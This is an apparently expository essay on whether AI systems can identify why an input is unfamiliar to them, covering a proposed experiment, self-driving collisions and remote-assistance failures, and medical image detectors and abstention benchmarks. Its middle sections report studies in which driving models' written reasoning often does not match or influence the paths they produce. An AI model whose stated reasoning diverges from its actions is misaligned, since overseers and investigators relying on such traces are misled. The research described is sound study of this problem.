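There appears to be no published experiment that directly tests whether models correctly report *why* an input is unfamiliar to them. Several come close.

*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested small language models with known training data on questions from inside and outside that data. None expressed significantly more uncertainty about the questions from outside it. A model trained on classical Chinese expressed uncertainty in 8.3% of its answers to familiar questions but only 3.5% of its answers to unfamiliar ones, apparently because it had copied the rhetorical habits of its texts. These models had not been trained as assistants, and the experiment measured whether they expressed doubt, not whether they gave reasons for it.

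Other work tries to identify the reason without relying on the model's own account. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) collects ten answers from a model and attributes its uncertainty to an ambiguous question, a gap in its knowledge, or both. When the researchers added a clarification to the question, uncertainty fell most for questions labelled ambiguous and least for those labelled as knowledge gaps, as it should if the labels are right.

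A model's own statements might reveal difficulty that standard uncertainty scores miss. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that a model often settles on one reading of an ambiguous question and answers it with apparent confidence, which keeps those scores low. Asking some models to state their uncertainty in words revealed the ambiguity better than the scores did.

A direct test could combine these ideas with the random preferences that Atkinson and colleagues used. Researchers would invent a few hundred islands, so that no existing text mentions them, and train two copies of a model on facts about them. Each copy would receive no facts about some islands and contradictory facts, such as two different capitals, about others. It would receive consistent facts about the rest, but some questions about those islands would be ambiguous.

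The two copies would have different gaps. An island called Velmora might be missing from the first copy's training data, while the second copy's data might give it two different capitals. Both copies should be unsure of its capital, but for different reasons, and neither the name nor the question would reveal which reason applies to which copy. This rules out the shortcut that Singh and colleagues found.

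The researchers would then ask each copy for its answer, and ask whether it is unsure and why. They would put the same question to outside explainers, including the other copy and a larger model, and give them the first copy's answers. To meet the standard of Song and colleagues, the outside explainers should be able to use as much computation as the self-report takes. Some should also see the first copy's answers when it is asked repeatedly, since contradictory facts might make a model alternate between two capitals, while missing facts might make it name many.

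Suppose there are 300 questions, 100 for each cause, so that guessing would give about 100 correct reasons. If a copy gives the right reason for 180 questions and the best outsider does so for 175, the copy's reports are often true but show little sign of privileged access. If the outsider gets only 120 right, the copy probably has information that the outsider lacks. If the copy itself scored 100, its explanations would be no more accurate than guessing, even if they sounded sensible.

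Finally, the researchers would change the supposed cause of the uncertainty. Training the first copy on facts about Velmora should remove its uncertainty, while the same amount of training on other islands should not. For the second copy, they would remove the contradiction from the training data, and for an ambiguous question, they would add a clarification. These interventions confirm what caused the uncertainty, but a correct report could still have come from a lucky guess or a mechanism separate from the one that produced the uncertainty.

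To test what the report depends on, researchers need to change the model's internal activity. They could ask about a known island while adding the pattern of activity that distinguishes islands the model never learned about from those it knows. If the report is grounded in that activity, it should change to "I have no information about this island". In other trials, they would leave the activity unchanged and falsely state in the prompt that the model had never learned about the island. If the model reports having no information as readily in these trials as it does after the internal change, its reports may reflect only a general signal that something is wrong, or a tendency to agree with the prompt.

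Missing facts may be the hardest cause to report correctly, because an absent example leaves no trace for the model to detect. The model would have to infer the gap from the absence of the signal that known names normally produce. It could therefore identify contradictory facts correctly but not missing ones, so the researchers should score each cause separately. A model that reports correctly on invented islands might also still be wrong about an overturned lorry, where the training data are far larger and it is much less clear what the model has "seen before".

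## Unusual situations in driving

A driving system has only seconds to explain an unusual situation in traffic, while researchers can spend weeks finding out why a model is unsure about an invented island. At 45 mph (72 km/h), a car travels about 20 metres each second and needs about three seconds to stop on a dry road, even with firm braking. If the system takes longer than that to describe an obstacle, the description may come too late.

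A wrong description can also lead to a harmful manoeuvre, and no default response is safe in every case. Stopping is usually sensible when a car meets something it can't interpret, but a stopped car can block a fire engine. Pulling over clears the road but may injure someone the car hasn't noticed.

### Three collisions

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle, driving itself with a human operator on board, hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the accident report of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never correctly predicted her path.

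*Blind Spot*, an account of the crash published by DeepLearning.AI, explains that the changing labels mattered because the system reset its tracking with each one and so failed to recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Suppose a system records an object 6, 5 and then 4 metres to the left of the car's path, one second apart. At that speed, the object will be in front of the car in another four seconds. If a new label erases the earlier positions, the only remaining record is of an object 4 metres to the left, which might be standing still.

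About 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to swerve around what it had classified as a stationary obstacle, but it dropped that plan when it identified a moving bicycle. By 1.2 seconds before impact it had determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable crash. Uber left that to the operator, who was looking at her phone. The NTSB's summary, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, gives her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and lists Uber's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors.

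The system therefore detected the object but failed to characterise it for more than four seconds. Separately, it failed to adapt because it had no forceful response available by the time it recognised the danger. A stable record that something was moving into the lane would have been enough for it to slow down earlier, even if it had not classified the object as a pedestrian.

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told investigators its revised software would have correctly identified the woman and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is the company's own claim about a case it had already studied, so it provides little evidence of how the software would handle the next unfamiliar road user.

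In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise explained in its recall notice the following month that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.

Pulling over after a minor side impact makes sense because it clears the lane, but with a person under the car, the car should have stayed still. It detected the collision but described it wrongly, then chose a manoeuvre that suited that description. In the pair (c, r) from the hotel example, this is a bad c. A cruder system that stayed still after every collision would have done less harm.

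A later collision, in 2026, went differently. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a student who was hurrying across the road between two vehicles. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press's report on the NTSB's preliminary findings, the car stopped in its lane almost immediately and the student walked to the kerb. A remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the side of the road. An explanation could hardly have helped the car before the impact, when it could only brake, but afterwards a person had time to decide when it should move.

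### Asking a person for confirmation

Waymo's cars can also send a question to remote staff before anything has gone wrong. The staff answer with information or advice while the software continues to drive. This is adaptation by handover, though the staff take over only a single judgement.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes videos of Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally ask staff to confirm that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the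 delays added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service in the area and told its cars to park.

Such a system can fail abruptly when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, so after ten minutes 200 requests are unanswered and a new one will wait five minutes. Each request may still be reasonable for the car that sends it. Waymo writes that the same procedure had worked in smaller outages.

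The cars apparently detected the dark signals and had a suitable rule for them, but the adaptation failed at the step where it depended on people. The characterisation was also incomplete, since "this signal is dark" fits both a single broken light and a city without power, which call for different behaviour. A car can wait for confirmation at a single broken light, but in an outage waiting is itself the problem. Waymo's remedy is to send its cars information about regional outages so that they cross such junctions more decisively. This resembles the experiment in which agents adapted better once researchers told them what had changed, although Waymo's account includes no figures for the delays or the effect of the update.

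Stanford CIS points out that some of the stranded cars were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard if they treat each car as a separate case. A larger emergency, such as an earthquake, could be worse, and might also cut the connection through which a car asks for help. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now require some proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

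A quick answer from remote staff can also be wrong. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped and sent staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt.

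The car had detected the right problem, included the correct description of it in its question, and already correctly chosen to wait. The confirmation then led it to make a bad decision instead.

The car should weigh such an answer against its own evidence. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the car gives a 90% probability to the signals being active, and that staff answer this kind of question wrongly 5% of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. A "No" multiplies them by 0.05/0.95, which leaves odds of about 0.47 to 1, or a probability of about 32%. That is far too high to drive on when children are about to cross, so the car should stay put and ask someone else. The same reasoning applies whenever the car has evidence of its own and a mistake in one direction is much worse than in the other.

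The incident was one of a series. Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software. School Bus Fleet reports that Austin's school district had counted at least 19 violations involving stopped school buses and that they continued after the update. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes another on 25 March. Stopped school buses are common in Austin, so the repeated failures also show that a known problem can persist after a repair.

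### From a description to a path

The newest driving models write a description and a plan in words before they act, which developers hope will help with rare events. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) sort these models into two designs in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*. In one, a single network interprets the camera images, writes the reasoning and produces the action. In the other, a slower language model guides a fast planner, which works out the movement and can enforce physical limits. The second design exists partly because a large model may be too slow to control a car directly.

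A driving model usually outputs a trajectory, a list of points where the car should be at fixed times. It can write these points as text, calculate them with a separate component, choose among ready-made paths, or refine random noise into a path. The component that produces the path may have access to the camera images as well as the written plan. It could rely on the images alone, in which case the plan would not explain the path.

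In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) prompt general-purpose models with a front-view image, the car's recent path and an instruction such as "use right lane". The model first describes the situation. It then chooses one of five speed commands, from strong braking to strong acceleration, and one of five steering commands for the next three seconds, and does the same for the two seconds after that. Finally, it writes 25 future positions for the car at intervals of 0.2 seconds.

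In the worked example, a car is travelling at about 110 km/h in the middle lane of a motorway and has just overtaken a truck. To move into the right lane, the car should keep its speed and steer slightly right, then slightly left to centre itself. The positions must specify this manoeuvre in metres. If they run straight ahead, the car stays in the middle lane regardless of what the model has written.

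The prompt's format also puts each reason after the command it is supposed to justify, so the reason can't have influenced the command, although the description of the scene could have. Models built for driving use other formats.

### Whether the car does what the model wrote

Wagner and colleagues built a dataset, KITScenes LongTail, to test how often a model's stated plan agrees with the path it produces. The dataset contains 1,000 nine-second scenarios recorded with six cameras in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. The scenarios include road closures, accidents, construction zones, snow, heavy rain, night driving and overtaking at more than 100 km/h. Ordinary driving would be a poor test because a plan to continue straight ahead agrees with almost any simple path.

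The researchers chose some categories because they are rare in an established dataset, where about 88% of scenes take place in daylight. A scenario that is rare in that dataset may not break any of a particular model's assumptions. The study measures performance in rare conditions, which overlap with novel ones.

To compare words with movement, a small language model converts each stated action into a list of numbers, z, that represents its meaning. The method then selects the reference action whose list, μ, points in the most similar direction:

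ŷ = argmax_c cos(z, μ_c)

This lets "slow down a little" and "decelerate slightly" count as the same action. Fixed rules classify the path. At an average speed above 60 km/h, for example, a sideways shift of less than 0.2 metres counts as steering straight, 0.2 to 0.6 metres as steering slightly, and more than 0.6 metres as steering fully.

The coherence score is the share of the four stated actions that match the path. Suppose a model plans to slow down slightly and steer slightly left for three seconds because part of the lane is closed, and then to hold its speed and steer straight. If the path runs straight at constant speed throughout, two of the four actions match and the score is 0.5. A scenario is fully coherent only if all four match.

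The table gives results for the ten models tested. The planning score runs from 0 for a crash to 10 for a path like the expert driver's. The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed earns up to 7, and a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction earns up to 4. To score the stated actions, the researchers used a kinematic model, a simple set of equations for how a car moves, to convert them into a path. The last column leaves out ties.

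| Model | Fully coherent scenarios | Score of model's own path | Score of stated actions | Stated actions better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 28.6% | 3.13 | 3.90 | 86.0% |
| OneVL | 39.1% | 3.91 | 4.42 | 80.0% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 15.9% | 4.69 | 4.30 | 46.2% |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14.0% | 5.06 | 4.69 | 37.9% |
| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50.3% | 3.65 | 4.01 | 75.8% |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 43.5% | 4.40 | 4.55 | 67.9% |
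| Molmo2-ER | 2.7% | 2.15 | 3.49 | 79.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.9% | 4.05 | 4.10 | 60.5% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 33.4% | 4.18 | 4.31 | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.7% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 85.1% |

The first four are driving models, the next three come from robotics, and the last three are general-purpose models. Even the most coherent model carried out all its stated actions in only half the scenarios. When the general-purpose models reasoned in Spanish or Chinese, that share was between 21% and 42%.

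Full coherence is a strict standard because all four actions must match. OneVL matched 77% of its individual actions, but a model that matched each action independently at that rate would match all four only 35% of the time. Some mismatches may also be borderline. When the researchers also accepted the second-nearest reference action, the scores of the two Alpamayo models rose by 11 percentage points. They regard such differences as small, and most of the disagreement remains.

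For eight of the ten models, the stated actions led to a better path than the one the model produced. Wagner and colleagues describe these models as having "a good planner trapped behind a bad decoder", where the decoder is the part that produces the path. The two exceptions, Nvidia's Alpamayo models, produced the best paths of all. Their paths rarely matched their stated actions, and following those actions would have made the driving worse.

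The stated actions were better only in relative terms, as they still scored below 5 out of 10 for every model. The comparison also favored them somewhat, because the researchers tuned the kinematic model on expert driving from the same dataset, whereas the ten models had no such preparation. In addition, some smaller models copied the car's past positions, and the researchers replaced those answers with a straight path at constant speed, so the stated plan beat the replacement rather than the model's own answer. This may explain much of the gain for Molmo2-ER, which often copied.

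The Alpamayo result could be due to the limited set of commands rather than poor stated plans. When the researchers reduced the expert's own driving to the same few commands and ran them through the kinematic model, the score was only 5.93. Five options for speed and five for steering, chosen twice in five seconds, can't express everything a good path contains, which is the vocabulary problem again, this time with manoeuvres instead of objects. A model could therefore have a sound plan, state it as well as the commands allow, and still produce a better path directly.

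### Removing or scrambling the reasoning

A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the written reasoning influences the path, so the researchers also tested the four driving models without the reasoning. They either hid it from the component that produces the path or stopped the model from generating it. The planning score rose from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5, from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2 and by 0.16 for AutoVLA, and fell from 3.91 to 3.85 for OneVL. These changes are close to the variation between repeated runs.

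In a second test, the researchers raised the sampling temperature for the Alpamayo models' reasoning until the text became a jumble of words and symbols. The driving paths stayed largely sensible, and the driving score fell moderately. Coherence fell much more, which was inevitable because the text no longer described a manoeuvre.

The cause may be how the models are built. OneVL calculates its path from internal reasoning that comes before the text, and a separate component writes the text, so the text can't affect the path. The Alpamayo models have access to the camera images while producing the path and may rely on them instead of the text.

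These tests also affect how to interpret another result. Three of the four driving models that write reasoning outscored three older models that do not. If removing the reasoning makes almost no difference, the written words probably did not give them the advantage. It could come from their training data, their size or reasoning that they never write down.

Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that they compare the path with the model's stated reasoning and don't observe how the model actually reaches its decision. Their evaluation is also open-loop, meaning that it scores a planned path against recorded traffic, so no other driver reacts and the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. On simulated drives, their planning score had a correlation of 0.59 with the result of driving the route. This was better than a simple measure of distance from the expert's path, but the score is only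 a moderate guide to how a real drive would end. The general-purpose and robotics models saw only the front camera, while the driving models saw all the views, so comparisons between the groups are unreliable.

### Tying the words to the image or the steering

One way to narrow the gap is to tie the reasoning more closely to what the cameras record. *AnchorReasoning* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) annotates 416,119 frames of rare driving situations from Waymo's recordings. In each frame, people selected up to five things that should affect the driving decision, ranked them and marked their locations. The annotations then describe what each thing implies for the car, combine these implications into a reason for the manoeuvre, and give the manoeuvre and the path.

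The researchers trained eight models on this material. On a measure based on human ratings of possible paths, these models scored an average of 1.6 points higher than the same models trained on the original driving data. The researchers also tested three of the models after training them with the reasoning but without the marked locations.

| Model | Original data | Reasoning without locations | Reasoning with locations |
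|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 6.66 | 7.10 | 7.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.37 | 7.44 | 7.54 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 5.21 | 7.35 | 7.56 |

The marked locations account for more than half of Alpamayo's gain but less than a tenth of the other two models' gains, which came almost entirely from training on descriptions and reasons.

A model's reasoning and its paths can both improve without one causing the other to improve. The main results score the two separately, so they don't show whether a model brakes because it has written that a cyclist is ahead. Bao and colleagues checked that the manoeuvres and paths in their training data agreed, which may make the models' reasoning and paths more consistent. But for part of the data they trained the models on paths alone, to preserve a direct route from image to action. This limits the damage from faulty reasoning, which is sensible for safety, but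 it also means the models may not use their reasoning when it is correct.

When the trained models located a relevant object, they named its type correctly at least 90% of the time. They were much worse at reporting what the object was doing or about to do, and most identified fewer than half of these states and intentions. In Tempe, this information mattered more than the object's type. Processing time is also an obstacle, because the models needed 4.5 to 7 seconds per frame, and a car at 45 mph travels 90 to 140 metres in that time.

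*SteerVLA* (Gao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses language instructions to guide driving. One model examines the scene, writes a short reasoning trace and issues an instruction, such as to slow down quickly and move slightly right before a stop sign. A second model produces the path from the camera image and the instruction, but does not receive the reasoning trace. To teach the second model to follow instructions, the researchers had a language model describe in detail how cars moved in recorded drives, so that each instruction in the training data matched a real movement.

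Tests of SteerVLA used a simulator where other traffic reacts to the car, which avoids the main weakness of the KITScenes evaluation. The driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by penalties for offences and collisions. SteerVLA scored 90.71 over 220 scenarios, compared with 85.94 for SimLingo, the best earlier system. Splitting the work between two models accounted for 2.87 points of this lead, and more detailed instructions and reasoning traces accounted for the other 1.90. On 11 types of unusual scenario, including construction zones and blocked junctions, the lead was 8.04 points.

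In one case, both systems gave the instruction to slow down behind a blue vehicle. SteerVLA slowed at once, while SimLingo reacted late and hit the vehicle. SimLingo showed the kind of gap between words and movement that Wagner and colleagues measured, whereas SteerVLA's words and movement agreed. A single case doesn't show how often they agree, and SteerVLA's second model also has the image, so it could disregard an instruction. A direct test would give that model deliberately wrong instructions and count how often it followed them.

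SteerVLA took 2.51 seconds to respond on one graphics processor. The simulation could be paused for that long, but the delay is too long for driving on a real road. Gao and colleagues expect to reduce it. On recorded drives from real streets, SteerVLA did about as well as existing methods, so the evidence for an advantage in unusual situations comes from simulation.

The kinematic model in the KITScenes study guarantees more agreement because it works only from the stated commands, and between 88% and 100% of individual actions matched. But if a car must do what its model writes, a false description of a collision leads directly to the wrong manoeuvre, as it did for Cruise.

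### What the car, remote staff and investigators need

In the last seconds before a collision, a car has to detect where things are, how they are moving and whether its path is clear. Explaining the situation in words adds little to this and currently takes too long. Explanations could be more useful when the car has already stopped or has time to choose another route. This was the case for the Waymo cars at dark signals and the one facing the school bus, and a correct explanation could have changed what they did next.

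Remote staff need a description that they can check quickly. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" is easy to answer, but it leaves out the car's evidence. A more useful message would say that the car stopped because it detected flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and that it will wait unless staff can see that both are inactive. In a power cut, staff need one message about the whole district instead of hundreds about single junctions. Whether the message explains how the network reached its judgement matters little to them, as long as it describes the road accurately.

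Investigators have months, and they need to know what the system did. In Tempe, the system had written no explanation of itself, but the NTSB could use recorded detections, classifications, speeds and video to establish when it detected the woman and how it responded. In Austin, the stored question and answer show that the remote agent made one of the errors. Without them, investigators might have thought the car had simply missed the stop arms.

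A reasoning trace would be riskier evidence. Wagner and colleagues consider traces more trustworthy for auditing than people assume, because the stated actions are usually better than the executed ones. For an investigator, that is a reason for caution. If a car hits a pedestrian at full speed and its trace reads "slow down for the pedestrian", the trace describes what the car should have done but doesn't explain why it crashed. The mismatch does suggest that the model had detected the pedestrian and that the fault arose in turning the plan into a path. With the model and the recorded images, the investigator could then rerun the model without the trace and see whether the path changes.

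## Unfamiliar cases in medical diagnosis

A hospital usually has hours or days to act on an unusual scan, so an explanation can still change what happens next. A radiologist can repeat the scan, ask a colleague or order another test. The best choice depends on why the case is unfamiliar to the system.

### Four reasons and four responses

Suppose a hospital uses a model to look for pneumonia in chest X-rays. The model was trained on X-rays of adults at other hospitals. A detector has flagged an image as unfamiliar.

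The hospital may have bought a new X-ray machine whose images have a different contrast. In that case, the patient's lungs are not unusual, so the hospital should recalibrate the system by correcting the images or by adjusting the model on scans from the new machine.

Alternatively, the patient may belong to a group missing from the training data. A child's chest has different proportions from an adult's, and this model was trained without examples of healthy children's chests. The developers need to collect children's scans with confirmed diagnoses, and the hospital should not use the model on children until they have.

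If the patient has a rare disease, specialists may know it well even though the training data contained one case or none. Collecting more data would take too long, because a million patients would include only about ten with a disease that affects one person in 100,000. The hospital should refer the patient to someone who knows the disease.

The disease may also be new to medicine, as COVID-19 was at the end of 2019. No specialist can name it yet, so doctors have to take samples, look for similar patients and alert the public-health authorities.

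| Reason | Response | Other scans that look unusual |
|---|---|---|
| New machine or hospital | Recalibrate | Nearly all from that machine, whether patients are ill or well |
| Unrepresented group | Collect data | Most from that group, on every machine |
| Rare disease | Refer | Almost none |
| New disease | Investigate | A growing number from ill patients, on every machine |

Confusing these reasons can harm patients. If staff mistake a new disease for a new machine, they may correct the images until the signs of the disease no longer stand out. If they mistake a new disease for a rare one, they may send each patient to a different specialist, who sees one odd case and has no reason to suspect an outbreak. If they mistake an unrepresented group for a rare disease, they will refer healthy children for tests.

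The last column of the table shows why a single scan is often not enough to identify the reason a case is unfamiliar. Several reasons can also apply at once. During an outbreak, for example, staff may X-ray very ill patients in bed with a portable machine, so the same images reflect both a new disease and different equipment.

### How well detectors flag unfamiliar scans

*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 detectors on 14 medical datasets. The detectors monitored three classifiers, one each for recognising dividing cells in tissue slides, surgical instruments in videos of gallbladder operations, and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The most important test used images that resembled the training data but differed enough to make the classifier unreliable, such as brain scans of patients with strokes or tumours.

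On these images, the best detector had an average AUROC of 96% and the next best 81%. The simplest score, the classifier's highest class probability, reached only 53%. One reason is that a classifier can be more confident about unfamiliar images than familiar ones. When the instrument classifier predicted "grasper", its average probability for that label was 79% on ordinary frames and 94% on frames of robotic instruments in operations on pigs.

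The best detector compares an image with the training data at many layers of the network, including early ones that respond to edges and colours, which a different scanner tends to change. It flagged tissue almost perfectly when the cell type, species, scanner and laboratory all differed from the training data, but did much worse when only the cell type differed. Gutbrod and colleagues conclude that its strong results depend heavily on detecting changes in how the images were made.

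That detector would therefore suit a hospital with a new machine better than one with a new disease. A patient with an unfamiliar disease will often have a scan on the usual machine, so the disease may be the only thing that differs. The researchers also tuned the detectors on samples from the same unfamiliar datasets, which a hospital could not do for a disease nobody had seen.

Other work also finds that unfamiliar images are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. A detector described in *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) perfectly separated very different images from the training data, but its average AUROC on similar images was 90%.

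These detectors produce a score that doesn't show which of the four reasons applies. Concept explanations of a detector could identify unusually low contrast or an unusual pale area in an image, but a radiologist would still have to decide whether the imaging machine or the patient was responsible.

### Telling a new machine from a new disease

Roschewitz and colleagues' method for separating changes in prevalence from changes in the images comes closer to identifying a reason. With 500 images, it correctly identified an average of 85% of prevalence changes and 89% of equipment changes. With 1,000 images, it identified 95% of prevalence changes and 85% of cases in which both prevalence and image characteristics had changed.

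However, a "change in image characteristics" could come from a new machine or a different mix of patients. Roschewitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish the two by itself, and suggest combining it with records such as patients' age and sex. The date the hospital installed a machine would often be just as informative.

The method also has no category for rare or new diseases. One patient with a rare disease would hardly affect a comparison of 500 images. A new disease that spread quickly would affect the comparison, but the method might classify the difference as a change in image characteristics, as it does with a new scanner.

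Standard terminology encourages this confusion. The survey *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives both different scanners and a new pandemic disease as examples of covariate shift. The disease is a doubtful example, because covariate shift requires an image to keep its old meaning, and hazy patches in the lungs that used to indicate ordinary pneumonia may now indicate the new disease. As in the example of the clinic where a symptom became more common, the correct response depends on a cause that the statistical description leaves out.

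*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests the detection of two kinds of novelty separately. One set of images shows diagnoses missing from the training data, and the other shows familiar diagnoses but comes from different devices, procedures or populations. A detector that did well only on the second set would be reacting to how and where the images were taken. But the second set groups new machines with new kinds of patient, which need different responses.

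### Learning the wrong signs of a new disease

Once doctors have recognised a new disease, developers can train a model on the first confirmed cases. Several teams did this for COVID-19 and reported that their models detected it accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used interpretability methods to examine such models and found that they relied on features unrelated to the disease. A later paper, *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches*, summarises these features as markers for the left or right side of the body, other annotations, and image borders.

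Suppose, for example, that all the X-rays of infected patients come from a hospital that prints an "R" in the top corner, and all the others come from a hospital that prints it at the bottom. A model can then classify every image correctly using only the letter's position. At a third hospital, which also prints the letter at the bottom, that model will classify every infected patient as healthy.

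DeGrave and colleagues found that the COVID-19 models appeared accurate but failed at new hospitals. A model that has learned to rely on the position of a letter on the X-ray needs different training data, in which the letter no longer predicts the diagnosis. Recalibrating the model would not help, because it has not learned to detect the disease. Without an explanation of the failure, however, new equipment would seem to be the cause and recalibration the obvious response.

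This is good evidence that an explanation can change which repair is appropriate. A test at another hospital might not have exposed the shortcut, because the letter would still work if the outside data contained the same pattern. DeGrave and colleagues also warn that good results on outside data don't prove that a model relies on signs of the disease.

Researchers, not the models, produced the explanation. A written report by such a system could have been as misleading as the hotel robot's remark about luggage, because it might have mentioned hazy patches that really were in the lungs.

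### When none of the listed answers is right

A doctor or a system has to recognise that none of the usual diagnoses fits before it can respond properly to a rare or new disease. Researchers have tested whether language models can do this by changing the answers to medical exam questions.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 multiple-choice questions and replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked which questions still worked, and 68 remained. They then gave six models the original and altered versions and asked them to reason step by step.

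All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 63 correct answers to 57, and OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 65 to 54. Both are trained to reason before answering. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 55 to 29, and the other three lost between 18 and 25 correct answers each.

Bedi and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that the models partly match familiar patterns instead of reasoning. That may be right, but the altered questions are also harder, because a model has to be sure that every remaining answer is wrong instead of only picking the best one listed. Whatever caused the decline, diagnosing an unfamiliar disease depends on being able to reject a list of plausible answers.

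Griot and other researchers in Belgium included questions that have no answer in MetaMedQA, a benchmark published in 2025. *Jev in Medicine* (Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho, 2026) describes the benchmark's design and uses it to test current models. MetaMedQA has 1,373 questions, each with four medical answers plus "None of the above" and "I don't know or cannot answer". "None of the above" is correct for 115 questions and "I don't know" for 162.

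Of those 162 questions, 100 concern an organ that doesn't exist. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025) describe one such organ, the Glianorex, for which they generated textbooks and exam questions. No real medical text discusses it, so a model can't answer from memory, which let the researchers separate memorised knowledge from reasoning.

The table shows how often models chose each of the two options when it was correct. The GPT-4o figures are from the original MetaMedQA work, as Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho report them. The GPT-5.5 and GPT-4.1-nano figures are from *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026).

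| Model | "None of the above" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no warning | – | 3.7% |
| GPT-4o, warned about unanswerable questions | – | 44.4–51.8% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 19.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.8% | 56.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 73.9% | 8.6% |

GPT-6 Sol answered 94.6% of the ordinary questions correctly, but abstained in only 14 of the 162 cases where it should have. This was a single run, and the prompt didn't mention that some questions might be unanswerable. The researchers who tested GPT-5.5 also asked it to rate its confidence and judge whether it needed more information. That may be why it did much better than the newer model, so the table is not a fair ranking. The model matters as well as the prompt, since GPT-4.1-nano did worse than GPT-5.5 in the same study.

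A warning could make a model decline questions it would have answered correctly. For GPT-4o, the warning increased the number of correctly declined questions from about six to between 72 and 84, a gain of at least 66. If it had also made the model decline one in ten of the 1,096 questions with a medical answer, the model would have lost up to 110 correct answers. A hospital might accept that trade, because a wrong diagnosis can be much more harmful than a declined one.

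Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho also tested Jev, a model that assigns probabilities to listed options and writes no text. On the 100 questions about the invented organ, it chose a specific medical answer 52 times, "None of the above" 38 times and "I don't know" ten times. "None of the above" is a defensible answer to a question about something that doesn't exist, so the official scoring may be a little harsh on those 38 answers, but the 52 medical answers were wrong.

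The wording of an option to avoid the listed answers affects how often a model chooses it, even when its practical effect is the same. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) removed the correct answer from medical questions and gave 17 models one such option at a time. On difficult real cases with three wrong answers, GPT-5.2 chose "None of the above" a little over half the time when it was offered, "I don't know" 25% of the time, and "I need assistance" 20% of the time. In the remaining cases, it chose a wrong answer.

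"I need assistance" is the closest of the three to a referral, which is the proper response to a rare disease, but the models as a group were least likely to choose it. In the Gemma and Llama families, larger models were better than smaller ones at finding a correct answer, but they also had a larger gap between that ability and their ability to reject a list that doesn't contain one.

Even when a model declines to answer, the cause may have little to do with the patient. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to delete details essential to answering a question. In general, this increased the tested models' uncertainty much less than adding an option to abstain did. If a model's uncertainty depends more on the list of options than on whether an important test result is missing, then "I don't know" is weak evidence that anything is missing.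 Guo and colleagues found that including "I don't know" among the options could even increase the number of wrong answers.

### Referring a case and giving reasons

A system can sometimes refer the right patients without explaining anything. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho tested GPT-6 Sol on 915 cases from published case reports, each with four possible diagnoses. It chose the correct diagnosis in 82.4% of cases and gave a probability for each option.

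Suppose a hospital accepts the model's diagnosis when the stated probability is at least 90% and refers the remaining cases to specialists. It would accept about 651 diagnoses (71.1%), of which 91.1% would be correct. The specialists would receive the other 264 cases, including about 103 of the model's 161 errors. The same paper cites earlier work on other diagnostic systems in which such referrals improved accuracy and reduced clinicians' workload.

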